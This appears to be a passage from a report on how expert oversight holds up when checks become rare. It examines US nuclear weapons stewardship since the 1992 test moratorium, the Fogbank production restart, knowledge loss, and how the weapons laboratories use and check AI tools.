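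He and colleagues found no sign that quality had suddenly dropped. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change (reverts) did not rise. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to fix a bug in the same part of the code than to add a new feature there. This is evidence against the simplest version of the worry, that less human review soon leads to much more broken code.

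This does not rule out that more errors got through. He and colleagues warn that reverts and quick fixes miss many defects, as well as code that works today but will be hard to maintain. The number of reverts can also rise without their share of pull requests rising. They estimate that reverts per developer rose by about 40 percent, against 80 percent for all pull requests. The study also covered only one company, with generous AI budgets and many new projects, chosen partly because it was such a favourable place to try AI.

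In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) see the same pressure in research on AI itself. They found that contributors to leading open-source AI projects were producing more code, while reviewers were writing fewer comments per line. They argue that the volume of AI output could overwhelm human oversight long before AI produces anything that experts cannot understand. If they are right, an institution could become unable to check all of its AI's work even while its experts keep their skills. However, fewer comments are only weak evidence of worse checking, because the code may have improved and given reviewers less to object to.

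Errors are also easier to discover in software than in most critical science. When a bad change breaks a program, users often complain within days and a developer undoes it, so the company learns about some of the errors its reviewers missed. An error in an assessment of an ageing nuclear weapon might go unnoticed for decades.

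## How are nuclear weapons judged without nuclear tests?

Since the 1990s, scientists at the US nuclear weapons laboratories have had to judge every year whether the country's ageing weapons would still work, without exploding one. AI did not cause this situation, but it is relevant here because the experts kept making difficult judgments after losing the most decisive way to check them.

### What ended in 1992

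Weapons designers relied on simulation codes long before 1992, but they could compare the results with nuclear tests. Around 1990, the sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed nearly fifty current and retired laboratory staff. *Knowing Machines* (MacKenzie, 1996) reports that no code contained all the relevant physics, so designers adjusted each one to fit measurements from earlier tests and did not use a new code until it could reproduce them. Even so, the energy released in a test almost never matched the prediction exactly, and designers considered a prediction within 25 percent pretty good. When a code did give the right answer, sometimes nobody knew why.

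Tests also trained people. McNamara (2006), in *TRUTH is Generated HERE*, describes this training at Los Alamos, where she spent six years as an anthropologist. Preparing a test could take several years and involve hundreds of people, from designers to crane operators. Beginners worked alongside experts and took on more responsibility as they learned. Tests were too expensive to repeat often enough for statistically meaningful results, so military planners trusted the designers largely because they had long produced devices that worked. The paper's title comes from a senior engineer who used to point at a map of Nevada, where the tests took place, and say that truth was generated there.

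Los Alamos carried out the last US nuclear test on 23 September 1992, the year Congress halted testing. Since then the laboratories have judged the weapons using old test results, better computer codes, inspections, and experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion. The old test results are from when the weapons were new, but the materials have since aged and the laboratories have had some parts replaced.

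The moratorium is national policy, because in 1999 the Senate rejected a treaty banning nuclear tests. In late 2025 President Trump ordered officials to start testing "on an equal basis" with other countries. *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (Lewis and Stein, 2025) pointed out that he had given the order to the Department of War, which does not test nuclear weapons, and that later statements by other officials did not clarify whether he meant explosions. The United States had apparently not resumed explosive tests by November 2026. That month, *Here's Why Palmer Luckey Thinks the US Needs to Start Testing Nuclear Weapons Again* (Bolt, 2026) reported a defence entrepreneur's call to resume them.

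### The yearly assessment

President Clinton ordered the yearly assessment in 1995, while seeking the test-ban treaty. He also promised that the United States would be prepared to leave the treaty and test if the secretaries of energy and defence lost confidence in a weapon they considered critical. Congress later wrote the assessment into law. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2007) found that each round took about 14 months and produced seven kinds of report. Once certified, a weapon stays certified until officials retire or decertify it. The assessment checks whether it still meets its original standards.

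The process begins with surveillance. Staff pick weapons at random, take them apart, and inspect and test the parts. They also fly mock weapons under realistic conditions. If they find something that might matter, they may open an investigation into its cause, the number of weapons affected, and the effect on safety or performance. Scientists at Los Alamos and Livermore, the two laboratories that design the nuclear part of each weapon, use codes and experimental data to estimate how that part would perform. Sandia, the third laboratory, does the same for the other parts and combines the results into a probability that the weapon would work.

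Los Alamos and Livermore then each write a report with Sandia on every type of weapon they are responsible for. These reports summarise work staff have already done. The next steps at Los Alamos are mostly rounds of review, according to *The Annual Assessment Reporting Process* (Shalles, 2020).

| When | What happens |
|---|---|
| February | The director appoints a "red team" of experts to challenge the reports |
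| March to July | Experts and managers review three successive drafts |
| April to August | Teams from Livermore present their own assessments of Los Alamos weapons |
| June | Military advisers hold a meeting on the whole stockpile |
| August | The red team submits its written findings |
| By 30 September | The director signs a letter to the secretaries of energy and defence |
| By 1 December | The head of US Strategic Command, which would use the weapons, signs a separate letter |
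| By 1 February | The two secretaries send the letters to the president |
| By 15 March | The president sends them to Congress |

Each director's letter must state whether the country needs a nuclear test to resolve any problem, and which tests might be valuable even if not necessary. The secretaries can add comments but cannot change the letters. Officials told GAO that they would notify the president and Congress of an urgent problem immediately rather than wait for the next round.

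### Where judgment enters

The laboratories assess the nuclear part of a weapon with a method called quantification of margins and uncertainties. They list the factors that matter most to performance and estimate how far each one is from the point where the weapon would no longer perform as designed. That distance is the margin, M, and the possible error in calculating it is the uncertainty, U. The laboratories want M to be sufficiently larger than U.

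For example, suppose some quantity must stay above 100, and the best estimate is 130, give or take 10. The margin M is 30, the uncertainty U is 10, and the ratio M/U is 3. If ageing lowers the estimate to 120, and scientists now think it could be off by 20, M/U falls to 1 and the true value might be right at the limit.

The ratio is easy to calculate, but people must decide which factors to include, how much an unfamiliar change could matter, and what ratio is high enough. An effect nobody has thought of appears in neither M nor U, so a weapon can have a high ratio and still fail. The method does not fully standardise these decisions. In 2006, GAO found important differences in how the laboratories understood and applied it.

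Surveillance involves judgment too, because someone must decide whether an oddity deserves an investigation. It can also miss problems. If one weapon in ten had a certain defect, an inspection of ten weapons chosen at random would miss it about 35 percent of the time (0.9 to the tenth power). Officials told GAO in 2006 that surveillance backlogs were affecting the laboratories' ability to make a complete assessment. Even a perfect inspection shows only the condition of the parts, and scientists still have to work out how that condition would affect the weapon's performance.

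The directors then draw a conclusion from all this. Laboratory officials told GAO that the directors do not always agree on whether their scientific tools are adequate, and that tools can be adequate without being able to answer every question that might arise. NNSA tells the laboratories not to use the technical reports to promote particular upgrades or new facilities. This rule is sensible because the people judging the tools would benefit from better ones.

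### Rival laboratories as reviewers

Los Alamos and Livermore have long competed to design weapons, and the assessment makes use of their rivalry. Each laboratory's red team includes experts from the other two weapons laboratories. Its members can interview employees without telling management first, and some are retired, which officials believe makes them more independent. But GAO found that the red teams had no budget of their own and could not run experiments or gather data, so they could only question evidence that others had produced.

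In 2009 Congress authorised a stronger check, in which each design laboratory evaluates the other's weapons. Shalles describes four Livermore teams, one for each type of weapon Los Alamos is responsible for. They show their preliminary findings to the Los Alamos technical staff and later brief the director in person. By law, such teams have access to all the surveillance and nuclear test data, and they make their own calculations and pursue their own experiments. They can therefore redo the important parts of an analysis, which tests it much better than reading a report would.

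The two laboratories may not be fully independent. Both draw on the same archive of old tests, so both may overlook an effect that never showed up in those tests, just as Schwartz's three AI models all missed the same terms. A rival laboratory also has good reason to find fault with a particular weapon, but less reason to doubt that anyone can assess weapons without nuclear tests. The laboratories receive several billion dollars a year for stockpile stewardship, and that funding depends on the belief that such assessments are possible.

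### The fear that designers would trust their codes

Three years into the moratorium, *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) argued that knowledge of nuclear weapons could die out. If designers stopped designing and trained no successors, the world would in a limited sense have "uninvented" the weapons. The documents would survive, but anyone building the weapons again would have to rediscover much of what the designers had never written down.

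Some of MacKenzie and Spinardi's evidence comes from the history of other countries' programmes. If written knowledge were enough, a country that obtained an American design could have copied it. The Soviet Union had a detailed description from the spy Klaus Fuchs, and Britain also began by trying to reproduce an American design, but MacKenzie and Spinardi conclude that both countries' work was closer to reinventing the bomb than to copying it. Similarly, Collins found that nobody managed to build a TEA laser from written sources alone. The weapons history is harder to interpret than the laser study, because most of the labour and expense went into producing nuclear material. A slow or costly programme is therefore poor evidence that its designers lacked know-how. MacKenzie and Spinardi call their evidence strongly suggestive but not conclusive.

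The interviews are more direct evidence. Designers said that a newcomer with a background in the relevant physics needed five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. One had tried to put everything a designer should know into a classified textbook but failed because the knowledge was "too dynamic". Interviewees estimated that the country had only about 50 to 70 good designers in the late 1980s.

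Many of these designers feared that their successors would trust the codes without knowing where they failed. Older staff remembered that during an earlier three-year moratorium, which began in 1958, people relied more on the codes and grew more confident in them, especially after some senior colleagues left. "Young folks really believe them if the old timers have left", one interviewee said. After testing resumed, one test showed that scientists had severely underestimated an effect of ageing, which cast doubt on many weapons. By the time of the interviews, designers believed they understood that effect, but they considered modern weapons less forgiving of mistakes.

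This is a rare historical example of experts becoming more confident in a model that was wrong. It does not show that the departure of senior staff caused the mistake, because the designers who stayed had also lost their test results, and more experienced designers might have made the same error without those results. The accounts of growing confidence are memories from about 30 years later.

MacKenzie and Spinardi warn that some of the witnesses' testimony was part of a campaign against a complete test ban, and that some of it might be an elite group defending its threatened occupation. But self-interest does not easily explain everything the designers said. In 1993, Los Alamos gathered 22 current and retired leaders to discuss its future. One predicted "no shortage of people who are willing to certify untested weapons" and said that if tests were impossible, the country should consider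 giving up its ability to design and certify weapons altogether. The record of the discussion contains no objection. The suggestion may have been a bargaining move, but following it would have threatened the designers' own jobs.

### What researchers found inside the laboratories

McNamara points out that Los Alamos spread the work of a nuclear test over many specialties, and no one person understood all of it. A designer who retires therefore takes away only part of what the laboratory knows. Surveillance may also be creating new tacit knowledge about how weapons age. Earlier designers needed it less because the laboratories regularly replaced old weapons with new ones.

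Younger designers may know that the codes have limits without knowing where those limits are. Designers used to find those limits when a nuclear test contradicted a prediction. Surveillance teaches people to recognise a corroded part, and experiments can reveal how the material behaves, but neither directly shows whether a designer has correctly judged what the corrosion would do in a nuclear explosion.

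McNamara met many people at Los Alamos who shared the designers' fears. Staff joked to her that they were dinosaurs or relics. One retiree said he was annotating the data from a 1980s test because someone without test experience might not know to allow for the many things that could affect the data's quality. A senior designer pointed out that lawyers have bar exams and doctors have medical boards, while weapons designers had only ever had nuclear tests. He asked who now "certifies the experts" and who would certify their replacements.

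Even so, she concluded that the weapons programmes were remarkably healthy almost 15 years after the last test. Many of the most experienced people had left, but nobody had openly challenged the credibility of the weapons. Los Alamos was hiring more newcomers than one might expect of an institution that no longer designed and tested weapons. She describes a young physicist who modelled explosions and worked closely with two respected senior designers. He called it "learning the lore" when they told him stories about the days of testing and taught him which practices were acceptable.

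Morale seems to have varied. McNamara reports that several people the anthropologist Hugh Gusterson interviewed for his study of Livermore found stockpile stewardship boring, and one compared it to "polishing turds". McNamara saw little of this boredom among the designers she met at Los Alamos. Good designers are unlikely to stay in a job they find dull, so morale could affect how much knowledge reaches the next generation. But the two researchers talked to different people at different places, and neither measured how many left.

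McNamara is optimistic mainly about the community's ability to reproduce itself and keep the nation's trust, which she demonstrates convincingly. But an anthropologist cannot tell by watching people work whether their judgments are still right. A group can recruit well, share a strong sense of purpose and tell instructive stories about past failures, yet be wrong about a weapon. Her paper is also a report from Sandia, one of the three laboratories, although it openly criticizes how they tried to preserve knowledge in archives and training courses.

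### Is the scientific basis eroding?

People with long experience of nuclear weapons disagree about how much confidence the assessments deserve. Hopkins and Sharp (2019), who were both senior scientists at Los Alamos, argue in *Issues in Science and Technology* that nobody can know whether the codes are good enough. They accept that stewardship has improved the science and the codes, but say the only unequivocal proof is a record of correct predictions, which no one can build up for weapons in their present condition without tests.

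The laboratories check their codes against old tests and reject a simulation that disagrees with the results for the weapon it models. Hopkins and Sharp reply that nearly all of those results came from newly made devices. An aged or refurbished weapon may differ only slightly from those devices, but a slight change can have a large effect in a system so complex and highly optimised. They argue that the standard has therefore slipped from "decisive, direct evidence of proper performance" to "absence of evidence of unacceptable performance". They also find it ironic that the moratorium requires more scientific judgment than before but has taken away the tests that developed it.

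Other experts judge the basis to be sound. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, concluded in 2002 and again in 2012 that the country could maintain reliable weapons without nuclear tests if it kept supporting the necessary people and facilities. Browne, who directed Los Alamos from 1997 to 2003, responded to Hopkins and Sharp in *Nuclear Stockpile Reliability*. He notes that the laboratories, the military and independent advisers had certified the weapons every year since 1997. He agrees that tests would increase confidence on purely technical grounds, but he fears that other countries would then test too. He also took Hopkins and Sharp's warning seriously enough to suggest that an independent group evaluate how much confidence the country should have in stewardship.

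Another respondent, the retired vice admiral Robert Monroe, demanded immediate tests and said that nobody had ever verified the codes. His claim about the codes goes well beyond what Hopkins and Sharp say, since they acknowledge that the codes have been compared with old tests.

The long run of favourable assessments is weaker evidence than it looks, because directors would report year after year that they needed no test whether the weapons were sound or had a flaw that only a test could reveal. Hopkins and Sharp say that tests revealed serious problems of this kind in the past. Years of surveillance are more reassuring about the flaws that inspections and ordinary experiments can find, which may well be most flaws.

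But Hopkins and Sharp set a standard that stewardship could never meet, however good it became. They do not name a weapon they think would fail, or estimate how likely a hidden flaw is. Testing did not fully meet their standard either. They concede that tests covered only some of the conditions a weapon might encounter, and that designers used judgment for the rest. Scientists have always relied partly on judgment, and the moratorium has made them rely on it more.

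Laboratory directors have an interest in defending stewardship because their institutions' budgets depend on it, and people who spent their careers on tests may overrate what tests can do. MacKenzie and Spinardi's list of interviewees also includes a John Hopkins of Los Alamos, probably the Hopkins of the 2019 article, so that article is not wholly independent support for the fears that designers expressed around 1990. Outsiders cannot settle the matter by reading the assessments, because under the U.S. Code's *Form of certifications regarding the safety or reliability of the nuclear weapons stockpile* (2025), any certification of confidence that the secretaries send to the president must be classified.

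Someone who agrees entirely with Hopkins and Sharp about the science might still oppose new tests. Experts quoted in *Experts: Full nuclear weapons tests would backfire on US* (Losey, 2025) expected other countries to follow an American test with their own and catch up on nuclear knowledge. The United States may be better off accepting slightly less certainty about its own weapons if that keeps its rivals from learning more through testing.

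### What carries over to AI

The moratorium stopped weapons scientists from running nuclear tests, but they kept doing the analysis themselves. In most other fields, AI is likely to take over the analysis while scientists can still run experiments. The moratorium is therefore a poor guide to how fast people lose skill when a machine does their work. It is better evidence about how experts behave when they rarely learn whether they were right. They can stay confident, and keep the confidence of others, for decades without a decisive test. Reviewers of a very accurate AI could end up in a similar position because they would rarely come across an error.

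Weapons codes are also easier to question than AI models. The laboratories that use the codes also write them, basing them mainly on established physics. A designer who distrusts a result can ask which approximation might have caused it, and a colleague can change that approximation and run the code again. An AI model is trained on data, and nobody can read its assumptions from the numbers that training produces. Most scientists who use such a model did not help build it. The difference is partly one of degree, since codes around 1990 already had up to a million lines and sometimes gave the right answer for unknown reasons. But the designers who feared blind trust in codes had colleagues who understood those codes far better than anyone understands a large AI model.

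Experience with a code also stays useful for longer than experience with an AI model. Designers worked for years with codes that changed gradually, so they had time to learn where the codes went wrong and to teach their juniors. Companies now replace their leading AI models within months, and a new model may fail in different places. A scientist's knowledge of when to distrust a model could be out of date before anyone else has learned it.

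Some of the laboratories' safeguards could be applied to AI's work with little change. An institution can ask a rival team to redo an important analysis, preferably with a different model and different data. It can also require a named person to state every year whether the evidence is still good enough and what further test would be worth having.

Weapons can also be designed to be easier to judge. In the mid-2000s NNSA proposed replacing some old weapons with new ones that had much larger margins, so that scientists could certify them without nuclear tests. McNamara quotes the agency describing this as a shift from "certify what we have built" to "build what we can certify". Congress soon stopped funding the project, but the idea also applies to AI. An institution could ask AI for a simpler design or a shorter analysis, and accept a somewhat worse result that its experts can check.

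## What knowledge did the US nuclear weapons complex lose?

It is hard to tell whether weapons designers' judgment has weakened since 1992, because nobody can check their conclusions against a nuclear test. The factories that make weapon parts provide firmer evidence, because when a plant resumes making a material after many years, the product can be checked against its requirements. The best-known case is a secret material in some US warheads, code-named Fogbank. The government stopped making it, later needed more, and at first could not produce it.

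### The Fogbank restart

Workers at the Y-12 plant in Tennessee made Fogbank in the 1980s. The government closed the production facilities in the 1990s and later dismantled them, keeping only a pilot plant that could make small test quantities. In 2000 NNSA began a programme to refurbish the W76, a warhead carried on submarine-launched missiles, and the work required new Fogbank. GAO found in 2009 that NNSA had kept few records of how to make the material, and that almost everyone with production expertise had retired or left.

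NNSA recognised the danger at the start and planned three precautions, but all of them went wrong. It intended to build a new plant early, practise in the pilot plant in the meantime, and consider a substitute.

The new plant was due to open in March 2005, which would have left two years to relearn the process before full production. Y-12 had not built a new manufacturing facility in 30 years. The contractor underestimated how long it would take to train staff and calibrate instruments, and it disagreed with NNSA about which safety rules applied. The plant opened about a year late. Work in the pilot plant stopped in 2003 when NNSA moved the money to other weapons. After it resumed in 2004, staff learned that certain techniques strongly affected the quality of the product, but they did less pilot plant work than planned.

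NNSA dropped the idea of a substitute for Fogbank in 2000, partly because it had made the material before and was confident it could do so again. Its own review of an earlier refurbishment had concluded that such assumptions were often wrong. There were also better reasons to keep Fogbank. Los Alamos's simulation codes could not show conclusively that a substitute would behave the same way, and the Navy preferred a material that had been through nuclear tests.

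In March 2007, six months before the first refurbished warhead was due, NNSA found problems with its final batches of Fogbank. It declared a "Code Blue", which made the material a priority across the laboratories and plants, but still missed the deadline.

TWZ's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes* recounts Los Alamos's explanation, published in its *Nuclear Weapons Journal* in 2009. The new team had reconstructed the process from historical records, but its product was purer than the original and lacked an impurity that turned out to be essential. The old process had left that impurity in the material, and nobody had recorded that it mattered, apparently because nobody knew. NNSA then revised the process to leave the same impurity in the new material.

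The first refurbished warhead was ready in September 2008, a year late. GAO put the extra cost at $69 million, about 2 percent of the $3.1 billion that NNSA then expected the programme to cost. Fixing Fogbank production cost $22 million, and developing a substitute after all cost $23 million. The other $24 million was spent keeping the Pantex plant in Texas, which assembles the warheads, on standby, partly to maintain its technicians' skills while they had no refurbished warheads to build. Totals of $92 million appear to include the substitute twice.

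### Lost knowledge or bad management?

In an August 2009 statement, reprinted in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), NNSA said it had never lost the recipe for Fogbank. It said the difficulties were to be expected when starting to produce a complex material from scratch, but conceded that the loss of experienced staff had "complicated" the task. It also said the new Fogbank was at least as good as the original.

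The denial is hard to reconcile with NNSA's earlier position. According to GAO, the agency drew up its precautions because it recognised that it lacked the knowledge, expertise and facilities to make Fogbank. The disagreement may be partly about wording, since NNSA had enough of a recipe to rebuild the process, but the first material made from it was unusable.

The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation blamed the delay on management. It objected to a newspaper report that the delay confirmed fears of eroding expertise, and argued that GAO had documented a badly run programme. The dates give this argument some support. If the new plant opened around March 2006 and, as the Center reports, produced Fogbank successfully from spring 2008, then relearning the process took about two years, as NNSA had estimated. If the plant had opened on time, the agency might have solved the problem by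 spring 2007 and met its deadline.

But the two years also resulted from lost knowledge, since a plant that had never stopped would not have needed them. The most plausible explanation is that the plant needed a long restart because know-how had been lost, and that poor management then delayed it.

Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile* recalls that people also cited the trouble with Fogbank as a reason to design new replacement warheads, since the complex could apparently no longer remake the old ones. The group, which favours eventual disarmament, uses the Los Alamos article to argue the opposite. It says that recovering the material took only some emphasis on the job, and that existing programmes are more than sufficient to keep the weapons safe and reliable. One successful restart cannot support so broad a claim, but it is evidence against the idea that the knowledge was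 permanently lost.

### What the records left out

Better record-keeping in the 1980s would have helped, but it might not have prevented this failure, because the original workers seem not to have known that their process depended on the impurity. Interviewing them before they retired might not have revealed it either.

Keeping the old process running would have worked better, because a team that still cleaned the ingredients the old way would have kept the impurity without understanding it. People can pass on a successful practice without knowing why it works, as happened when visitors copied the layout of a working TEA laser. This is harder once a factory has closed and its successor has to meet modern safety standards, because the new team must change some steps and cannot tell which changes are harmless.

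An AI system trained on the Fogbank records would have lacked the same knowledge. It might have helped the engineers suspect the impurity sooner, by proposing more explanations or searching the old data faster, but someone would still have had to make and test the material.

The team came to understand Fogbank better than its predecessors had. It knew that the impurity mattered and could control the amount, whereas the earlier workers had relied on a side effect of their cleaning method. A future change of supplier or equipment is therefore less likely to ruin the material without anyone knowing why. This suggests that an institution can rebuild lost expertise, at least when it has old records, an original product to compare with, and time for failed attempts.

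NNSA also noticed that the 2007 batches were unusable before it knew how to make good ones. It could still check the material after losing the ability to make it, which is further evidence against the claim that checking always requires the skill to do the work. But NNSA based its assurance that the new Fogbank would work on showing that it met its design requirements. The original had also been through nuclear tests, which the moratorium ruled out for the new material. The checks could therefore miss an important property that nobody has written into the requirements, though no public evidence suggests that Fogbank has one.

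### Other materials that the complex stopped making

Fogbank was unusual in how much of the story became public, but the complex has let other production lapse too.

| Material | When production lapsed | What NNSA did when it needed more |
|---|---|---|
| Fogbank | By the 1990s | Built a new plant and rebuilt the process by 2008 |
| A plastic in the B61 bomb | Before the refurbishment of the 2000s | Failed to make a substitute, then took the plastic from dismantled bombs |
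| Some high explosives | Not made at scale since 1993 | Was still restoring production in 2020 |
| "Binary" alloy | About 2006 | Used old stock until it restored production in 2026 |

GAO found that NNSA spent $11 million on a substitute for the plastic in the B61, a bomb carried by aircraft, after tests showed that the original failed under certain conditions. The agency could not make the substitute hold the necessary shape. It then turned out that the military no longer used the bomb in the conditions that made the original plastic fail. The requirement to withstand them dated from the 1960s, and nobody had reviewed it before the work began. Once the military dropped the requirement, the original plastic was good enough. NNSA had the written requirement but did not know that the reason for it had disappeared.

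The most recent restart came on 5 November 2026. The Department of Energy's *U.S. Restores Key Nuclear Weapons Manufacturing Capability After 20 Years* (2026) announced that NNSA had approved Y-12 to make binary alloy again. The alloy is used in radiation cases, which enclose essential weapon components. For two decades the country had relied on a limited supply made earlier. Before the approval, experts from Livermore and Los Alamos evaluated the manufacturing process and the finished material. This review was a sensible precaution after Fogbank, where a small change in the process unexpectedly altered the product.

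The Department of Energy did not explain why production had stopped or what the restart required, and it did not say that anyone had lost the know-how. A factory can stop production because its customer has enough stock, and its equipment may be a bigger obstacle to restarting than lost knowledge.

An earlier warning probably concerned the same alloy. In October 2020 GAO described important capabilities for manufacturing with depleted uranium, a by-product of making nuclear fuel, as dormant. GAO found that one of the alloys had no substitute and that the complicated process for making it had not run for more than a decade. According to Defense Daily's *Complicated Restart of Niobium Alloy Production at DoE*, GAO warned that future weapons programmes would fall behind schedule unless the plant could produce ingots of the alloy within three years. If this is binary alloy, NNSA's approval came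 about three years after that deadline. Remaining stock may have covered some of the gap, and the public announcement does not mention a delay to any weapon.

### The retirements that everyone expected

In all these cases the complex had stopped practising a skill, but people whose skills it still used were also retiring. After the Cold War, as plants closed and laboratories shrank, the contractor workforce on NNSA's weapons programmes fell from about 52,000 in 1992 to 26,000 in 2003. In 1999 a commission created by Congress warned that retirements could further erode the remaining expertise.

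GAO reported in 2005 that the eight weapons sites had about 10,200 workers with critical skills, 37 percent of whom were over 51. The average retirement age was 60, so many could be expected to leave within a decade. However, between 2000 and 2003 the sites had hired 69 percent more critically skilled workers than they lost. GAO judged their efforts to recruit and retain such workers "generally effective", and almost all of the 20 managers it interviewed believed they had the staff they needed.

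The hiring figures were a good sign, but they are weak evidence of how much knowledge passed from one generation to the next. GAO assumed that a recruit needed two to three years of on-the-job training. That may be right for the technicians and engineers in the count, but weapons designers told MacKenzie and Spinardi that designers take much longer to train. Recruits also waited one to two years for a security clearance, and could not learn the classified parts of the job until they had it. If the clearance took two years and the training three, the recruit needed a mentor who would stay for five years.

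Two years after GAO's favourable assessment, Y-12, one of the eight sites, could not make usable Fogbank. The assessment was not exactly wrong, because GAO had asked whether the sites could carry out their current missions, and most of the people who knew how to make Fogbank had left before GAO started counting staff. But Y-12's failure shows that counting staff reveals little about whether a site still has a skill it isn't using.

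Anyone who was over 51 in 2003 is now over 74, so nearly all of those 3,800 people must have left. No public study seems to have tracked what they passed on. The sites still employ tens of thousands of people, and the laboratories have completed their assessment of the weapons every year. These facts rule out a collapse, but they don't show whether today's staff are as skilled as the people they replaced.

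### Archives

Los Alamos keeps its weapons documents in a classified library, the National Security Research Center. The center holds millions of documents, some dating back to the Manhattan Project, which built the first nuclear weapons in the 1940s. By 2020 it had six laboratories for digitising and preserving its collections (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2020). Staff have also interviewed weapons experts to map how the main concepts relate, so that others can find what they need. An AI tool now searches part of the collection.

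Los Alamos National Laboratory's best example of useful records comes from Rocky Flats, a closed Colorado plant that made thousands of plutonium pits, the cores of nuclear weapons. In the laboratory's *The knowledge issue* (2026), Jason Kritter, who heads the division responsible for the archive, writes that workers at Rocky Flats documented every process in detail and that the records now help Los Alamos make better-informed decisions. Kritter has an interest in the archive's reputation and gives no example of an error that the records prevented, but the claim is plausible because even the few records left by Fogbank's makers were enough to reconstruct most of the process for making it.

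Kritter also stresses mentoring and the deliberate transfer of tacit knowledge, for lessons "that can't be found in manuals or databases". Even thorough documentation may omit something important because its writers didn't notice it. A detailed account of every step may also make readers less likely to suspect that something is missing.

### A graduate course in nuclear weapons

Since 1996, Los Alamos has taught its newer weapons scientists in a formal course, the Theoretical Institute for Thermonuclear and Nuclear Studies (TITANS). *Learning the business* (Laird, 2025), the laboratory's account of TITANS, describes a three-year course with 10 to 15 students, who spend up to 20 hours a week on it. They come from the divisions for theoretical design and computational physics. Many arrive knowing one specialty well, and none has a background that covers all of weapons physics.

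Much of the course is about the simulation codes. Students learn how a change in the inputs should change the result, and how to compare an answer with a rough hand calculation. Joyce Guzik, one of the three physicists who run the course, wants them to see that they can almost work out the answer before starting the simulation. She told Laird that people often run a simulation and assume it is right when it may not be. Around 1990, older designers had feared that their successors would develop this habit. In the final year, each student writes a thesis on a current or possible future problem with a weapon and defends it before a panel that can fail them.

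If its classes ran back to back, the course has had nine or ten since 1996, with roughly 90 to 150 students in total. That is many for such a small field, though many will have left or gone into weapons work other than design.

A senior designer asked McNamara who would certify the next experts, and the thesis defence is a partial answer. A panel can expose weak reasoning and ignorance of the codes' limits. But it has no new nuclear test to check the student's conclusion against, so it could miss a mistaken belief that its members share with the student.

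Los Alamos has published no pass rates or comparison of graduates with other staff, so the case for TITANS depends on its design. The laboratory could evaluate the course by giving graduates, and similarly experienced colleagues who had not taken it, the details of old nuclear tests they had never studied. Both groups would predict the results or look for errors planted in simulations of those tests, and the laboratory could check their answers against the measurements in its archive. Los Alamos may already have run such a trial, which would probably be classified.

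## What does AI do in the weapons laboratories, and who checks it?

Los Alamos teaches its newer weapons scientists to question the answers they get from simulation codes, and they now have answers from AI to question as well. The three US weapons laboratories use AI to design hardware, search old records and speed up simulations. The Department of Energy, NNSA's parent department, also wants to use it for safety reviews and weapon certification. The table ranks these uses by how easily someone would notice a mistake, starting with the easiest.

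| Use | What goes in | What comes out | How a mistake would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designing a test vehicle | Requirements and simulation tools | Design options | The vehicle fails a test |
| Inspecting printed parts | Camera images | Measurements | A second measurement disagrees |
| Searching old records | Scanned documents and a question | Relevant documents and summaries | A reader opens the document, but nobody may notice a missing one |
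| Imitating a simulation code | Results from the code | Fast estimates | The full code gives a different answer |
| Drafting safety documents | Rules and facility records | Safety analyses and work plans | A reviewer spots a missing hazard, or an accident reveals it |
| Helping to certify weapons (planned) | Designs, simulations and test data | Evidence for a decision | Perhaps never, without a nuclear test |

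The laboratories' public descriptions give no error rates, so the order depends on what kind of check each use allows.

### A test vehicle designed with AI

Aires Tide is a cone-shaped vehicle for measuring the heat and vibration a nuclear weapon would undergo on its way to a target. Sandia, Los Alamos and Livermore developed it with an NNSA plant in Kansas City. It was the first demonstration of the Genesis Mission, a programme President Trump launched in November 2025 that uses AI to speed up research.

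The engineers connected AI to simulation tools they already used. Daniel Turner, who led the project at Sandia, explained the division of work in SIGNAL Media's *Turning the Tide in AI Mechanical Engineering*. If an engineer wants a structure that holds the payload in place without letting it overheat, the AI simulates possible structures, compares the results and offers several options. Engineers no longer have to set up each calculation by hand, but beginners may have learned from that work which assumptions matter.

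The Aires Tide vehicle was 15 times cheaper and seven times faster to develop than with traditional manufacturing, according to the National Nuclear Security Administration's *NNSA Announces Aires Tide, a National Security Innovation Developed Using AI* (2026). Sandia National Laboratories' *Aires Tide, a new concept for fast-tracked flight tests* implies a smaller speedup of nearly five times, since the team designed, built and tested several vehicles in five months, which would normally take about two years. Neither account separates the effect of AI from that of 3D printing, which produced the vehicle's body in under six days and may account for much of the saving.

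In May 2026 the team dropped two smaller versions from a balloon at about 32,000 feet and recovered one. Sensors measured shock and vibration. NNSA called both flights successful but did not say in its announcement what would have counted as failure. A drop like this can quickly reveal a weak structure or an unstable shape, but it is a poor test of whether the design can withstand heat. Even without air resistance, an object falling from that height would reach only about 440 metres a second, while a long-range missile's warhead re-enters the atmosphere at several kilometres a second. Sandia National Laboratories describes Aires Tide as a concept demonstrator not meant for production.

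AI also inspects parts as 3D printers make them. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *AI at LLNL* describes a system that photographs each printed layer and measures small variations in its shape. Staff can check its measurements against X-ray scans of the same part, but the laboratory demonstrated the system on a component too large for conventional scanning. The system would be most useful for parts that large, but its errors would also be harder to find.

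### Searching the archive

The AI tool Terrier searches more than two million documents in Los Alamos's classified archive. It relies on the map of weapons concepts that staff drew up by interviewing experts. Bartman (2025), in *Mapping knowledge for machines*, notes that physicists, engineers and manufacturers may use different terms for the same thing, so a search for one group's term could miss the others' documents. The map helps Terrier find all the relevant documents, whichever term they use.

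*Fetching for knowledge* (Bartman, 2026) describes how software converts scanned pages into text. Language models then write a summary of each document and pick out keywords, which weapons experts can review. When a scientist asks a question, Terrier returns results from documents that address it, and the scientist can ask follow-up questions.

Terrier links its answers to the source documents, so scientists who doubt an answer can check the original. This safeguard works only if people follow the links, and they may read Terrier's AI summaries instead. *Revealing Hidden Data at Scale Using AI* (Ham, 2026), a presentation by the Terrier team, lists preventing hallucinations among the project's challenges.

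A missing document is much harder to notice. Earlier text-recognition software often misread pages, which left documents poorly indexed, and a scientist has no obvious way to know when a search misses a relevant report. Terrier also has to hide documents that a user is not authorised to see, so even a search that works perfectly may return incomplete results.

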